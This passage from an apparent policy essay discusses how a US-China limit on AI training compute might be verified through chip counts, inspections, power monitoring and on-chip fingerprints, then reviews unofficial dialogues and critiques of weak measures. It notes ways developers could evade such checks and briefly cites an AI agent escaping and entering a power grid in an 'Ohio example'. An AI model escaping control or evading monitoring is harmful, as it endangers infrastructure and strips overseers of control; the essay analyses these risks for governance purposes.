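Chip counts alone are too uncertain to enforce this limit. Epoch AI estimates that China has between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents in smuggled chips, and the difference would fill 40 clusters of 32,500 H100 equivalents each. Beijing would have the same trouble counting chips in the United States, which has about 16 million H100 equivalents. A 1% error in that figure would leave room for nearly five clusters.

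Inspections would give firmer numbers, but inspectors might learn about a site's security and other hardware as well as its chips. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over one another's territory only with approved sensors of a set resolution. Inspectors at AI sites could likewise carry equipment that recorded only agreed information, such as how many chips were running.

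Power use is harder to hide. With cooling and networking, 32,500 H100s need roughly 45 megawatts. But the newer B200 has, by its specifications, about 60% more processing power per watt than an H100, so an inspector who knew only the power supply could badly underestimate the compute. Training also tends to make power demand fluctuate, because thousands of chips calculate and pause together, but an operator can smooth this out with batteries or pointless calculations. A developer could also avoid attention by using a smaller site for longer. At 10 megawatts, the same training would take a little over 13 months, by which time the model might be well behind the frontier.

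Records kept by the chips themselves would be the most direct check on what the agreement limits. In the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a training record that matched them, and the inspector would repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was genuine.

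The sample could be small. If a country had a million chips and used 32,500 of them to break the limit, each randomly chosen chip would have a 3.25% chance of being one of them. The chance of missing them all after *n* choices is 0.9675<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at 91 chips. But this works only if every chip can be sampled. Smuggled or undeclared chips would never appear in the sample, so hardware records still depend on a reliable count of chips.

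Each country also distrusts the other's hardware. China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of putting back doors in its chips, and American officials would be just as reluctant to rely on records kept by Huawei's. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and paying people to find faults in them. Some proposed monitors would also work without detailed knowledge of the AI chip. Nvidia's recent chips can already prove to a distant customer that they are genuine and running approved software, but that proof does not show how much training they have done. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, including monitoring devices outside the chip and protection for whistleblowers, but cautioned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

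Even if the two governments could verify the compute limit perfectly, a fixed limit would allow more dangerous models over time. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and they may need less still if they train a model on a stronger one's answers. The governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

Researching verification is much safer than agreeing to a limit that relies on it. Engineers can check a claim about how much compute a developer used without making any model more capable. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of such tests took effect in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a small cluster of old chips and try to cheat each other's monitoring systems.

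### What unofficial talks have produced

Track-two meetings have prepared at least two official steps, according to people who took part. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used these unofficial meetings to suggest who might meet and what they might discuss. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that the government brought the results into formal negotiations. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said years of quiet discussion had made possible the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

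Beran and Shanahan were both involved and may overstate the talks' importance. Beran's account is stronger evidence because she describes a specific use of the unofficial channel while she was in government. Shanahan's claim is harder to check, since Biden and Xi might have endorsed such a modest principle anyway.

Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, with Sisson and Jiang among the participants. It has led to papers such as *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and other members of both delegations. At a separate meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese scientists recommended work on verification. These meetings have produced proposals officials could use, but no agreed definition of human control and no tested verification system.

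Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that participants in the private dialogues can speak more candidly because they do not have to reach a public consensus. The privacy also means outsiders can't tell how far the two sides agree. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, which runs its own dialogues, said the meetings could buy time and prepare the ground but could not replace government leadership. Chan also thinks approval from top leaders matters, especially in China.

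### Are these measures too weak to matter?

Critics can fairly object that the measures most likely to pass the test restrain nobody. A glossary does not make a model safer, and a notice is sent only after an agent has escaped. Al-Sayed thinks a channel modeled on the nuclear ones would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable. She worries that focusing on messages between states would hide the developers' responsibility. The channel could also give leaders an achievement to point to while they put off harder decisions. Because it would have only two members, it would not help a country like Australia.

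Supporters reply that even small measures can prevent serious mistakes. A notice cannot stop the agent from entering the grid, but it may stop a government from responding to an accident with an attack. Sheehan thinks the best near-term result is "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. George Chen of The Asia Group adds that other countries may follow the example of a US-China notification system (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

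The reply is convincing for accidents that one side might mistake for attacks, but much less so for the danger of losing control of a very powerful model. A company in a hurry could train such a model even while both governments exchanged accurate notices. For that danger, the best argument for starting small is that the two countries cannot yet verify a limit on training and could use the time to learn how. That argument holds only if somebody pays for the verification work and lets engineers from both countries do it.

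Washington can also do a good deal without Beijing. It could require American companies to report incidents promptly, so that it has information to send through the channel. In the Axios interview reported by Brown, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States needed to "start worrying more about resilience and defense". In the Ohio example, a stronger password system might have kept the agent out of the grid.
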